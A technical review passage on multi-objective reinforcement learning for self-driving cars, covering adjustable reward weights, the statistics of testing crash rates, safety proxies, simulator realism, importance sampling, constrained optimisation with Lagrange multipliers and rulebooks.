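Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, handled safety through a fixed core reward rather than the adjustable weights. Their car drives through towns in the CARLA simulator using a front camera. The core reward covers collisions, road departures, lane keeping and progress. Four weights between 0 and 1 control driving style: aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency. During training, they reuse each drive by replaying the stored experience with different weights, as if the car had been driving under those preferences.

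To measure the effect of each weight, they set it to six levels from 0 to 1, drew the other three at random, and ran 20 drives per level, 480 in all. Going from 0 to 1 changed the driving as follows:

| Weight | Significant changes |
|---|---|
| Speed | Higher average speed |
| Comfort | Lower average speed, less jerk |
| Aggressiveness | Stronger acceleration, more jerk |
| Efficiency | Gentler acceleration |

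The differences between weight settings could be large. In one right turn at a junction, the car's sideways acceleration reached 4.2 metres per second squared with all the weight on aggressiveness, compared with 0.9 with all the weight on comfort. The car's speed peaked at about 4.1 metres per second under the speed setting and averaged about 2 under the comfort setting.

The efficiency weight had no significant effect on average speed. Surmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the car saves energy by driving steadily instead of slowing down. The result is unsurprising given their formula, because the efficiency reward is proportional to speed and shrinks with throttle and acceleration. To make this weight trade speed for energy, an engineer would have to change the efficiency reward.

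How the driving styles affected safety is unclear. Surmann and colleagues report collision rates only as averages over 540 weight settings, so fewer collisions under comfortable settings could hide an increase under aggressive ones. The car also completed only 57 percent of its route on average, and the study did not account for traffic lights.

A fixed safety reward also doesn't guarantee that the car is equally safe at every setting. Under the published coefficients, the car loses about 5 points for hitting another vehicle and 5 more for ending the drive. At full aggressiveness, cornering at 4.2 metres per second squared earns 0.42 points per step, or 4.2 per second, so less than three seconds of it offsets those penalties. The car also loses any reward it could have earned later, which makes crashing less attractive than this comparison suggests. Still, if passengers are to choose a driving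 style, which a later section considers, the team has to test separately how often the car crashes at the extreme settings.

### Random weights at large scale

When simulation takes little compute, a team doesn't need to choose training weights carefully. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator built at Apple that runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One network controls every road user, but each gets its own random weights on reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. As a result, some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic.

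The network receives only the weights of the vehicle it is controlling at that moment. It has no direct indication of whether the car ahead is reckless, so it has to learn to handle all kinds of drivers. The random weights make the policy adjustable and also vary the behaviour of the training traffic without anyone having to script it.

A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. At the stated price of less than $5 per million km, the run cost less than $8,000. Lowering the red-light weight after training made the car more likely to run red lights, with no retraining needed. With weights that put safety first for every vehicle, the simulated cars averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, but the comparison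 favors the policy because its cars shared the road only with cautious copies of themselves, faced less random disturbance than in training, and received near-perfect information.

The same policy also outscored the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, which is the strongest evidence that an adjustable policy needn't drive worse than a specialised one. But other teams built those systems using different training methods, so a fairer comparison would be with a GIGAFLOW policy that had fixed weights and the same amount of training.

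*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* describes a University of Tartu team's attempt at a similar approach with less computing. Their better network had a tenth as many parameters as GIGAFLOW's and trained on 57 years of driving. On one set of CARLA routes it scored 29 out of 100, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. The two projects also used different maps, so scale may not explain the whole difference, but the result shows that random reward weights alone don't produce a good driver.

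The Tartu team also checked whether each weight had the intended effect. Cars left the road more often when the weight on the penalty for doing so was very low, but above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the weight made no difference. The team suspects that cars gain little from hitting the road edge unless the weight is very low. If so, the lack of effect above 0.25 is due to the task and not a failure of the network.

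Cars with a collision weight below 0.1 made up a tenth of the traffic. At least one would be present in 19 percent of random pairs, but 49 percent of collisions involved one, and the other car's weight made little difference. Passengers in a car with a high collision weight are therefore still at risk from cars with a low one. A team that tests its safest setting only among other safe cars will overestimate how much that setting helps.

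The reward didn't penalize cars for running a red light in the oncoming lane, and raising the weights didn't fix this. In the team's benchmark tests, which set every reward weight to its maximum, some cars still swerved into the oncoming lane to get past red lights. This maneuver accounted for about 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected.

Newer projects keep the GIGAFLOW design but give the car camera views. Rowe and colleagues randomise the weights for each simulated car, then use one chosen setting for driving. *Pictura* (2026) picks new values for most weights on every drive but fixes the weights on speed and elapsed time, which gives the others a fixed reference. *Argus* (2026), which covers the move from simulated to real cameras, also varies the speed at which each car should reach its goal.

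### Two styles of the same planner

*EvaDrive* (Jiao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trains a planner that proposes many paths, scores each on several objectives and refines the undominated ones over several rounds. The paper describes the planner's driving style as adjustable through the weights. In its equations, however, the weights are part of the training loss and not an input to the planner, so a new style appears to require retraining.

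They tested a conservative and an aggressive weighting on NAVSIM, the benchmark of four-second plans described earlier, using its first version:

| Measure (out of 100) | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Time to collision | 96.4 | 96.2 |
| Progress | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| Total score | 93.5 | 94.9 |

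The aggressive version gained 3.4 points of progress and lost almost nothing on safety. Progress has 5/12 of the weight in this version of the formula, so the gain adds about 1.4 points to the total, which accounts for the whole difference between the two versions. Perhaps the conservative version was needlessly slow. It's also possible that the test missed the added risk, because the plans last only four seconds and the other drivers in recorded traffic can't react to the car. In either case, a team that chose by total score would pick the aggressive version.

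Jiao and colleagues also tried learning the weights during training. This shifted the weights towards whatever reduced the loss most easily, which does not necessarily improve the driving. The planner then produced too little variety, so they went back to setting the weights by hand.

### Testing an adjustable policy

To check whether a policy responds to a weight, the engineer can vary that weight, hold the others fixed and plot the outcome it should affect. If the policy doesn't respond, the line is flat. Surmann and colleagues instead drew the other weights at random, which gives an average effect and can hide a weight that matters only at some values of the others. A flat line may also be correct, if the same driving is best across the whole range. To find out, the engineer can train a separate policy at one setting where the line is flat. If that policy drives differently and scores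 higher under those weights, the adjustable policy has failed to learn that setting.

Gaps in coverage appear as empty stretches on a plot of outcomes, like the one between 2 and 19 metres per second in the truck study. The engineer can test more input weights near the gap without further training. If that doesn't fill it, the engineer can train further at the corner weight between the two neighbouring policies. The engineer can also score every tested policy under every weight setting. If the driving produced by one input keeps scoring highest under other weights, the network isn't matching its driving to its input.

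An adjustable policy may drive worse than specialists, which are policies each trained for one fixed set of weights. This is the hardest failure to detect, because the adjustable policy's trade-off curve can be smooth and still lie entirely below the one specialists would reach. None of these driving studies compares an adjustable policy with specialists trained in the same way for the same length of time. Pathare and colleagues come closest, reporting a lower cost per metre for their adjustable policy than for their earlier single-reward policy in a similar setting. A team can make this comparison by training specialists at two or three weight settings it might use and testing all the policies on the same trips.

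Whether one adjustable policy saves training time depends on how many weight settings the team needs. If it takes five times as long to train as a specialist policy for one setting, it saves time only if the team needs more than five settings. But a team that doesn't yet know which trade-off it wants can seldom say in advance which settings to train for. It can use the adjustable policy to find a promising setting, then train a specialist there and keep whichever drives better.

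## Testing whether the measured trade-off is real

A plotted front shows test results, which may differ from the car's real trade-off. The policy that looks safest may have done well by chance on its test trips, its hard-braking count may predict crashes poorly, or the simulated drivers may behave unlike real ones. A team that picks its operating point from the plot could therefore give up efficiency without gaining safety.

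### How many trips a crash rate needs

A policy that crashes with probability p on each trip has a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n trips without a crash. The usual 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would occur only 5 percent of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five trips the bound is 45 percent. Pathare and colleagues tested each truck setting on five trips, so a setting with no crashes in testing could still crash on almost half of its trips. For large n the bound is close to 3/n, so a company needs about 1.5 million km without a crash to show that a car crashes less than once per 500,000 km. Some researchers use a slightly more cautious interval. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) gives a bound of 7.1 percent for no events in 50 runs, where this formula gives 5.8 percent.

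Comparing two settings takes more trips. If their true unsafe rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of runs needed for each setting is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of seeing a difference where there is none at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

| Unsafe rates to tell apart | Runs per setting |
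|---|---|
| 2 percent and 1 percent | 2,300 |
| 0.4 percent and 0.3 percent | 55,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 | 470,000 |

At 20 seconds each, the runs in the last row would take one machine 109 days per setting. The middle row matches the gap between the two methods in Le and Malikopoulos's intersection study, whose 5,000 runs were too few to tell which method was safer.

Real crashes are even rarer. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in any one time step between one in a billion and one in a million, and warns that even extremely large data sets give noisy estimates.

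Testing both policies on the same scenarios makes a difference in crash rates easier to detect, because scenarios where both crash or neither does no longer add noise to the comparison. If the safer policy crashes only in scenarios where the other also crashes, distinguishing a 2 percent crash rate from a 1 percent rate takes about 780 scenarios instead of 2,300. The saving is usually smaller because each policy changes the traffic around it, so the two runs of a scenario diverge.

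### Lucky points on the front

Suppose that 20 weight settings all have the same true unsafe rate of 2 percent, and a team tests each on 1,000 trips. The average setting will have 20 unsafe trips, but the luckiest will have only about 12, so it will look 40 percent safer than average even though its true rate is the same. Such settings are likely to end up on the Pareto front because lucky results make a policy harder to dominate. Luck also affects filtering. If 500 settings all crashed on an average of one trip in ten, about 295 of them would still pass a five-trip test.

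Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that it is worst when samples are small, measurements are noisy and the candidates are nearly tied. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) works out the case of a new candidate that is exactly one standard error worse than the current one. If the candidate happens to test better and the team adopts it, the test has overstated its quality by 1.53 standard errors on average.

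More searching can make the problem worse. In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) tuned a program that predicts credit risk to optimize two measures of accuracy. They picked the undominated settings on one set of data and remeasured them on fresh data. Some were now dominated, so they calculated the hypervolume twice, once for the best of the chosen settings and once for the worst.

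| Hypervolume | 200 settings tried | 500 settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| On the data used to choose | 0.643 | 0.656 |
| Fresh data, best of the chosen | 0.627 | 0.638 |
| Fresh data, worst of the chosen | 0.606 | 0.572 |

The measured front improved, but some points on it would have given a user worse results than before. The experiment used one small data set with one training run per setting, so the size of the effect may be different in driving.

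The remedy is to retest the undominated policies on scenarios that were not used to choose them, and to plot the new results. Policies that turn out to be dominated in the retest should stay on the chart, because dropping them would again favor policies that got lucky. The retest also has to cover every objective. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) shows that a setting can look undominated in a sample but be close to the true front on only some of the objectives. It is sensible to use a few hundred trips per setting in the search and save most of the trips for the retest.

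A team that compares many settings also needs a stricter standard for calling a difference real. One option in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. If the team compares 20 settings against the current one, an accepted error rate of 5 percent drops to 0.25 percent for each comparison.

### Differences between training runs

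Training a policy twice with the same reward weights can produce different driving behavior, because the network's starting values and the traffic it trains in are random. A number called the seed determines these random choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote."

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) measured how much scores varied between random seeds on eight simulated robot tasks that penalise unsafe behaviour, such as touching obstacles. They trained eight methods with 20 seeds each. With two seeds, the 95 percent margin of error averaged about 90 percent of the mean score. It fell to 40 percent with three seeds and 22 percent with five. With ten, it ranged from about 5 percent on the easiest tasks to 30 percent on the hardest. A narrow margin can be luck. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to agree, so the margin was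 narrower with three seeds than with 20.

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few when the results are heavily skewed. Crash rates would be skewed if most runs produced a careful driver and a few produced a dangerous one.

For a score such as route completion, the number of seeds per setting is

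n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference the team wants to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, arrives at 16 seeds for a difference of 5 percentage points and about 100 for 2 points, which fits a σ of about 5 points. It warns against using the wobble of the score during a single run as σ, because that doesn't measure how much separate runs differ. At 22 hours per training run, comparing two settings would take one machine 29 days for a 5-point difference and six months for a 2-point one.

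A team that will put one particular trained policy in the car doesn't need so many runs. It can test that policy on many trips and ignore the other seeds. But if the team wants to know what a weight does, or expects to retrain after every update, it does need them, because extra trips with one policy won't show how the next one will drive. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* makes a matching distinction in how to report results. A confidence interval describes the average over seeds, while a tolerance interval gives the range in which most individual policies should fall. A company that must use whichever policy its training produces should look at the tolerance interval.

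### Hard braking, time to collision and near misses

Because crashes are so rare, many driving studies count something more frequent in their place.

| Stand-in | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Decelerations above a threshold | A car that brakes too gently to avoid a crash scores well |
| Time to collision | Seconds until impact if both road users keep their speed and direction | Tailgating at the same speed as the car ahead gives an infinite time |
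| Near misses | Encounters in which a measure such as time to collision passes a threshold | The count depends on the threshold |

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of hard braking as an indicator of crash risk. It compares ten years of police-reported crashes on about 166,000 stretches of road in California and Virginia with hard braking recorded through Android Auto, Google's system for using a phone in a car. Hard braking was recorded on eighteen times as many stretches as crashes were. Stretches with more hard braking per mile also had more crashes per mile, after accounting for road type, ramps and number of lanes.

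The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia than in California. The model's coefficient on the logarithm of the hard-braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. If the model uses natural logarithms, a road with twice as much hard braking had about 17 percent more crashes in Virginia and 1.4 percent more in California. Halving a car's hard braking would therefore probably not halve its crashes.

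The study also compares roads rather than ways of driving. In one example, a merge between two busy California freeways had over 70 times the state's average rate of hard braking on freeways and more than 80 crashes in ten years. The layout of the merge probably causes both. If one policy brakes less hard there than another, it might be leaving more room or reacting too late.

A smaller study came closer to finding a shared cause. According to *Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026), Hunter and colleagues compared eight intersections with traffic lights over four and a half years. Hard braking more than 400 feet before the stop line was strongly associated with rear-end crashes. That association makes sense, but it is no reason to expect a similar one between hard braking and collisions with pedestrians.

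A stand-in for safety can also stop reflecting safety once the reward penalises it. If training punishes hard braking, the policy may learn to keep its distance, or it may learn to brake softly when it should brake hard. The team can guard against this by testing with at least one safety measure that isn't in the reward function. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* points out that researchers developed time to collision around human reaction times, so a short time may be less dangerous for a self-driving car that reacts faster. This matters more when comparing a car with human drivers than when comparing two settings of the same car.

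Near misses can give an estimate of crash risk, with an extra step. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, fits a curve to the most dangerous encounters and extends it to the point of collision. For a threshold of 1.5 seconds to collision, the share of near misses that end in a crash is

(1 + 1.5ξ/β)^(−1/ξ)

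where β describes how widely the near misses spread below the threshold and ξ how quickly the curve runs out. Suppose β is 0.25 seconds. With ξ at −0.1, about 1 near miss in 9,500 is a crash. With ξ close to 0, it is 1 in 400. A sample of 100 near misses leaves a standard error of about 0.1 on ξ, so the estimated crash rate could be wrong by a factor of ten. The method needs far fewer trips than counting crashes, but it still needs thousands of near misses to separate two similar settings.

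### Simulated traffic that doesn't react, or reacts wrongly

Many simulators replay recorded traffic, so the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt scenes from real recordings and ran four learned planners in them twice, first with traffic that followed the recording and then with vehicles that braked when something blocked their path.

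| Outcome, out of 656 runs | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Collision not the tested car's fault | 195 | 9 |
| Collision that was its fault | 113 | 139 |

Nearly all the collisions in the first row with replayed traffic were rear-end crashes, in which a recorded vehicle drove into the self-driving car, which was no longer where the original driver had been. The increase in the second row could be due to chance. In 5 to 6 percent of the runs, rerunning the same planner also changed whether it crashed.

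Replay can therefore distort the front by making cautious driving look more dangerous than it is. A higher safety weight slows the car, so more of the replayed vehicles run into it and the collision count rises. Counting only at-fault collisions removes most of this error. But it can also hide real danger, because a car that brakes for no reason and gets hit from behind isn't at fault under this rule.

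Reactive traffic can be wrong too. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, tested planners in two kinds of reactive traffic. In one, each vehicle followed the car ahead according to a formula. In the other, a model trained on recorded driving controlled the vehicles nearest the tested car. These are some of the scores on difficult scenarios, out of 100:

| Driver | Formula traffic | Learned traffic |
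|---|---|---|
| The recorded human | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed (rule-based planner) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned planner) | 68.8 | 75.7 |

The two planners swapped ranks. The human driver's low score suggests that the formula traffic was less realistic than the learned traffic, since a drive that went well on the road shouldn't score so badly in a copy of the same scene. The learned traffic also matched real times to collision more closely. However, it may favour learned planners, because both the traffic and those planners imitate recorded drivers.

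A team can run the same check by replaying the human's drive in its own simulator. It can also plot the Pareto front between safety and efficiency in two kinds of traffic. If two weight settings swap places in the safety ranking from one kind of traffic to the other, the simulations don't show which setting is safer.

Realistic traffic alone does not make a simulator match real driving. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the difference between simulated and real driving. It describes how a simulator that is more forgiving than real driving can give false confidence, while one with faults of its own can raise false alarms. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both sensor accuracy and safety outcomes, so there is little evidence on which simulator flaws change a test's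 result.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) ran matching tests in a simulator and with a small physical car on indoor tracks. The simulator understated how much the real car's driving varied. Flaws in the simulated sensor data affected behaviour more than flaws in the simulated steering and braking. Freeway driving is very different from these tests, but if simulators also understate variation in full-size cars, margins of error from simulation are too narrow.

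A model may behave differently after engineers convert it to run on the vehicle's smaller computer, according to one participant in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies. The final comparison should therefore use the version that will run in the car.

### Rare-event simulation

Plain simulation spends almost all its time on trips where nothing happens. Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common and then corrects for having done so. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for crashes is

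crash rate = (1/N) × sum of p/q over all simulated crashes

Here N is the number of simulated trips, p is a trip's probability in normal traffic, and q is its probability in the altered simulation.

Suppose the car ahead makes an emergency stop on one trip in 10,000, and the tested car then hits it half the time, so the true crash rate is 1 in 20,000. The team changes the simulation so that the stop happens on half of all trips. About 250 of 1,000 simulated trips then end in a crash, and each crash counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00005, which matches the true rate, with a standard error of about 5 percent. Plain simulation would need almost 7 million trips for the same precision.

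*TeraSim* (2025) applies this idea to whole traffic scenes. It starts from a model of how often events happen in ordinary driving, raises the number of simulated crashes per mile, and then corrects for the increase so that the estimated crash rate stays unbiased. The correction relies on the model, so if emergency stops are twice as common in reality as in the model, the estimated rate of crashes involving them will be half the true rate, however many trips the team simulates.

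The method can also miss a danger. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns that it can fail when the altered simulation doesn't cover all the relevant events. Suppose cyclists cause as many crashes as emergency stops do, but the team has made only the emergency stops more common. A thousand trips will almost certainly include no cyclist crash. The estimate will be half the true rate, and its small margin of error will make it look reliable.

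This is a serious problem when tuning weights, because different policies crash in different ways. A cautious policy may have trouble mainly with vehicles behind it, and a brisk one with vehicles that cut in. If the team designs the altered simulation around the cautious policy's crashes, the brisk policy will look safer than it is. The team must therefore repeat the search for dangerous situations for each shortlisted policy, ideally with some unaltered simulation as a check. It must also check that the crashes are realistic, because *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that existing methods can produce crashes in which drivers never try to brake or swerve, or vehicles move in physically implausible ways.

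### Recorded moments are not competing policies

Recorded driving avoids the simulator's errors but brings a different problem. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, by Mohammad Elayan and Wissam Kontar, found that only 0.23 percent of self-driving moments were undominated, using recordings from two places in Washington, D.C. Cars that could drive themselves under limited conditions made a series of left turns at four city intersections. Another 21 cars, with more basic automation that a driver must supervise, mostly stayed in one lane on half a kilometre of freeway.

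Elayan and Kontar gave each moment three scores from 0 to 1:

- Safety is high when the car's distance from other road users is normal or better for the situation.
- Efficiency is high when the gap to the vehicle ahead is short and the vehicle behind doesn't have to exaggerate the car's speed changes.
- Interaction is high when jerk and deceleration are low.

When a measurement was missing, occasionally because no vehicle was ahead or behind, they filled it in from similar moments at the same site. They then compared every moment with every other. The 43 undominated moments averaged 0.92 for safety, 0.94 for efficiency and 0.76 for interaction, while the rest averaged 0.76, 0.80 and 0.50.

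The percentage sounds like a verdict on the cars, but random numbers would give nearly the same one. Since 43 is 0.23 percent of the total, there were about 18,700 moments. If each of n moments gets three unrelated random scores, the average number of undominated moments is roughly

(ln n + 0.58)² / 2 + 0.8

For 18,700 moments, that is 55 moments, or 0.29 percent. For 1,000 moments it would be 2.9 percent, and for a million it would be 0.01 percent. The share depends mainly on how long the cameras ran, so it can't measure how well the cars drove.

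One car also could not have chosen between the moments, even at the same site, because each score depends on what other drivers had just done. A car that correctly brakes hard for a pedestrian gets a low interaction score. The efficiency score doesn't include speed or travel time, so a car creeping along in a queue can score well because its gap is short.

Elayan and Kontar acknowledge that the recordings cover few vehicles and few manoeuvres. Their scores could still support a narrower comparison, in which an analyst groups moments with similar speeds, gaps and surrounding traffic and looks for the undominated moments within each group. That would show which responses to a situation worked better in the next second or two. It would not give a front of policies, because braking early in one moment changes the situations that follow.

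## Using limits and priorities instead of weights

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain in efficiency make up for a loss in safety. In the earlier example, the penalty for one crash equaled the reward for 500,000 km of driving, and a larger weight would only increase that distance. Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, object to this "finite exchange rate" because, for some pairs of objectives, no gain in the less important one should make up for a loss in the more important one.

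All driving carries some risk, so a team can't reject every trade-off between safety and efficiency without ruling out driving altogether. But it can set a limit on unsafe driving and maximise efficiency within that limit. It can also rank the objectives, so that the car uses efficiency only to choose between options that are about equally safe.

An exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* shows how a limit differs from a penalty. One policy earns a reward of 90 with a safety cost of 12, and another earns 70 with a cost of 5. If the cost limit is 8, only the second policy meets it. With a penalty instead of a limit, the first policy still scores higher if each unit of cost subtracts less than about 2.9 from the reward.

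### A limit and its multiplier

Let E be a policy's average efficiency and U its unsafe rate, such as the share of trips with a crash. The task is to

maximise E subject to U ≤ d

where d is the highest unsafe rate the team accepts. The most widely used method, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds a number λ called a Lagrange multiplier and trains the policy to maximise the Lagrangian:

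L = E − λ(U − d)

After each round of training, the program measures U and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(U − d))

Here α is a step size. While the policy breaks the limit, U − d is positive, so λ rises and the next round penalises unsafe driving more. Once the policy is safer than the limit requires, λ falls and efficiency counts for more.

At any given λ, the term λd is the same for every policy, so maximising L means maximising the weighted sum E − λU. The multiplier λ is therefore a safety weight that the program finds automatically. Sunberg and Kochenderfer also used λ as a safety weight in their freeway study, but they set it by hand.

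### The policy that the multiplier misses

Because the multiplier is a weight, it can't find policies that weighted sums miss. If the four policies from the section on sweeps must have a safety of at least 0.75, D fails with 0.70. C is the best choice because it is the most efficient of the other three, with an efficiency of 0.66, but no weight selects it.

The multiplier method alternates between B and D instead. D has the highest Lagrangian when λ is below 1.25, and B has the highest above that. Suppose λ starts at 0 and the step size is 1. D falls short of the requirement by 0.05, so λ rises by 0.05 per round until it passes 1.25. Training then switches to B, which exceeds the requirement by 0.15, so λ drops by 0.15 and training returns to D. From then on, training spends about three rounds on D for each round on B.

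Averaged over those rounds, safety is exactly 0.75 and efficiency is 0.7875, well above C's. But three quarters of the rounds use a policy that breaks the limit. If the engineer stops training at an arbitrary round, the car gets either D, which isn't safe enough, or B, which is less efficient than C.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) use a simple example in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* to show that, under a limit, sometimes no weighted sum of rewards leads to the best policy. They instead give the policy the multiplier as an input and keep updating the multiplier while the policy runs. They prove that the resulting actions match those of the best policy. In a car, this could amount to the lottery described earlier, with D driving most of the time. That is hard to defend if the limit is meant to protect people on every trip.

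A team that has already tested a set of policies can discard those below 0.75 and take the most efficient of the rest, without needing a multiplier. Raising the requirement from 0.70 to 0.95 then selects D, C, B and A in turn. But C has to be in the set first, and finding it takes something other than a weighted sum, such as the weighted maximum or a planner that enforces the limit directly.

### Keeping the multiplier steady

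Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) that the standard update to λ tends to oscillate and overshoot, so the policy breaks the limit during training. The update sums past violations, which keeps λ high for a while after the policy has become safe. They add one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the violation is changing.

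*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that both kinds of update still need retuning for each environment, and that a large λ can destabilise training. One of its remedies is to divide the weighted sum by 1 + λ. The weights then become 1/(1 + λ) for efficiency and λ/(1 + λ) for safety, which add up to 1. In the four-policy example, a λ of 1.25 gives the safety weight of 0.556 at which B and D tie.

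Rare crashes make the updates to λ noisy. Suppose the limit is one crash per 500,000 km and the program updates λ after each 10,000 km batch of driving. A policy exactly at the limit crashes in about one of every 50 batches, so λ falls slightly after most batches and jumps after the one with a crash. Limiting a quantity that can be measured in every batch, such as estimated risk or closeness to other vehicles, makes the updates steadier, but that quantity may predict crashes poorly.

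Limiting the expected total cost of a trip also doesn't guarantee safety at every moment, as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* points out. A car could meet such a limit by driving very carefully on freeways and carelessly past schools.

### A limit on risk to other people

In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) limited the risk to everyone in traffic. They trained a simulated car on 1,300 recorded traffic scenes and tested it on 75 others. For each nearby road user, the program multiplies the probability of a collision by the likely harm, which depends on the speeds and masses involved. The safety cost gives equal weight to the average risk, the inequality between people's risks and the worst possible harm. A separate reward covers speed, progress, smoothness, arrivals and crashes.

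| Training | Risk to others | Risk to the car |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.398 | 0.082 |
| Safety cost as a fixed penalty | 0.158 | 0.045 |
| Limit of 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.031 |
| Limit of 0.75 | 0.088 | 0.031 |
| Limit of 0.6 | 0.071 | 0.029 |

Tighter limits reduced the risk to others, and the car was also safer than with the reward alone. At the limit of 1.0, the methods reached similar rewards in training, which suggests that the extra safety reduced efficiency only slightly. However, Li and Okhrin don't report trip times.

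The table doesn't show that a limit works better than a penalty. Li and Okhrin tried only one fixed penalty, and another might have done as well. The versions with a limit also replayed rare, dangerous moments more often during training. Without this extra replay, the risk to others with a limit was between 0.134 and 0.165, about the same as with the fixed penalty, and it was highest under the tightest limit. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the replay. When the limit was 1.0, only the version with both the extra replay and a memory of recent traffic met it in training.

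### What a limit costs at an intersection

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) also measured efficiency in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*. Their simulated car crosses an intersection without traffic lights. A run can end with the car reaching its destination, stalling until time runs out, or committing a violation (a crash or a broken traffic rule).

| Method | Arrived | Stalled | Violation | Speed (m/s) |
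|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 75.4% | 3.5% | 21.1% | 8.5 |
| Limit, one multiplier | 74.5% | 13.1% | 12.4% | 7.6 |
| Limit, multiplier varies by situation | 64.4% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 6.6 |
| Fixed rule at every step | 9.2% | 86.2% | 4.6% | 3.8 |
| Adaptive rule at every step | 92.3% | 3.2% | 4.5% | 7.3 |

With a single multiplier, the car committed far fewer violations but stalled more often, so it arrived about as often as before and drove a tenth slower. In a harder test, a left turn through dense traffic, the limit cut violations from 35 to 23 percent of runs and raised arrivals from 61 to 68 percent. Arrival rates varied widely within each method, with standard deviations of 10 to 19 points, so small differences between the first three rows are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

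The limit was also looser than it looks. Li and colleagues set it at 0.2 and gave each crash a cost of 5, so without discounting, at most 4 percent of runs could end in a crash. But the discount factor is 0.99 per tenth of a second, so a crash ten seconds into a run counts for only 37 percent of its cost. If there were no other costs, the limit would allow such a crash in 11 percent of runs. A team that wants to limit the crash rate has to convert that rate into a discounted cost before training.

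The last two methods in the table use a control barrier function, which limits how fast a safety margin may shrink. If the margin is 0.5 and may shrink by at most a fifth per step, it must be at least 0.4 at the next step. When the policy outputs an action that would break this limit, a filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the limit.

With a fixed rule, the car mostly stood still. The adaptive version loosens the rule when the policy's predictions are fairly certain and tightens it when they aren't. With this version, the car arrived ten times as often, with practically the same rate of violations. Both versions also use a more risk-averse learner than the first three methods. Without a rule, that learner arrived in 89.4 percent of runs and committed violations in 10.1 percent, so the adaptive rule roughly halved violations.

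### Rulebooks

When every available action breaks a fixed limit, the limit gives no guidance, but priorities still let the car choose the least bad option. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a system of priorities they used at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company.

In a rulebook, each rule has a score for how badly a possible drive breaks it, with zero for full compliance. The score for a speed rule might be the number of seconds spent above the limit, and the score for a collision rule might be the energy transferred to human bodies. The rulebook also ranks the rules. One drive is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it breaks some higher-ranked rule less badly.

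Suppose a parked vehicle blocks part of the lane. The car can stop behind it, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary to leave more room. Getting past has the highest priority. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, the car crosses the boundary, and if lane keeping ranks higher, it squeezes past. The rulebook can also leave those two rules unranked, which makes both ways of passing acceptable until someone decides between them.

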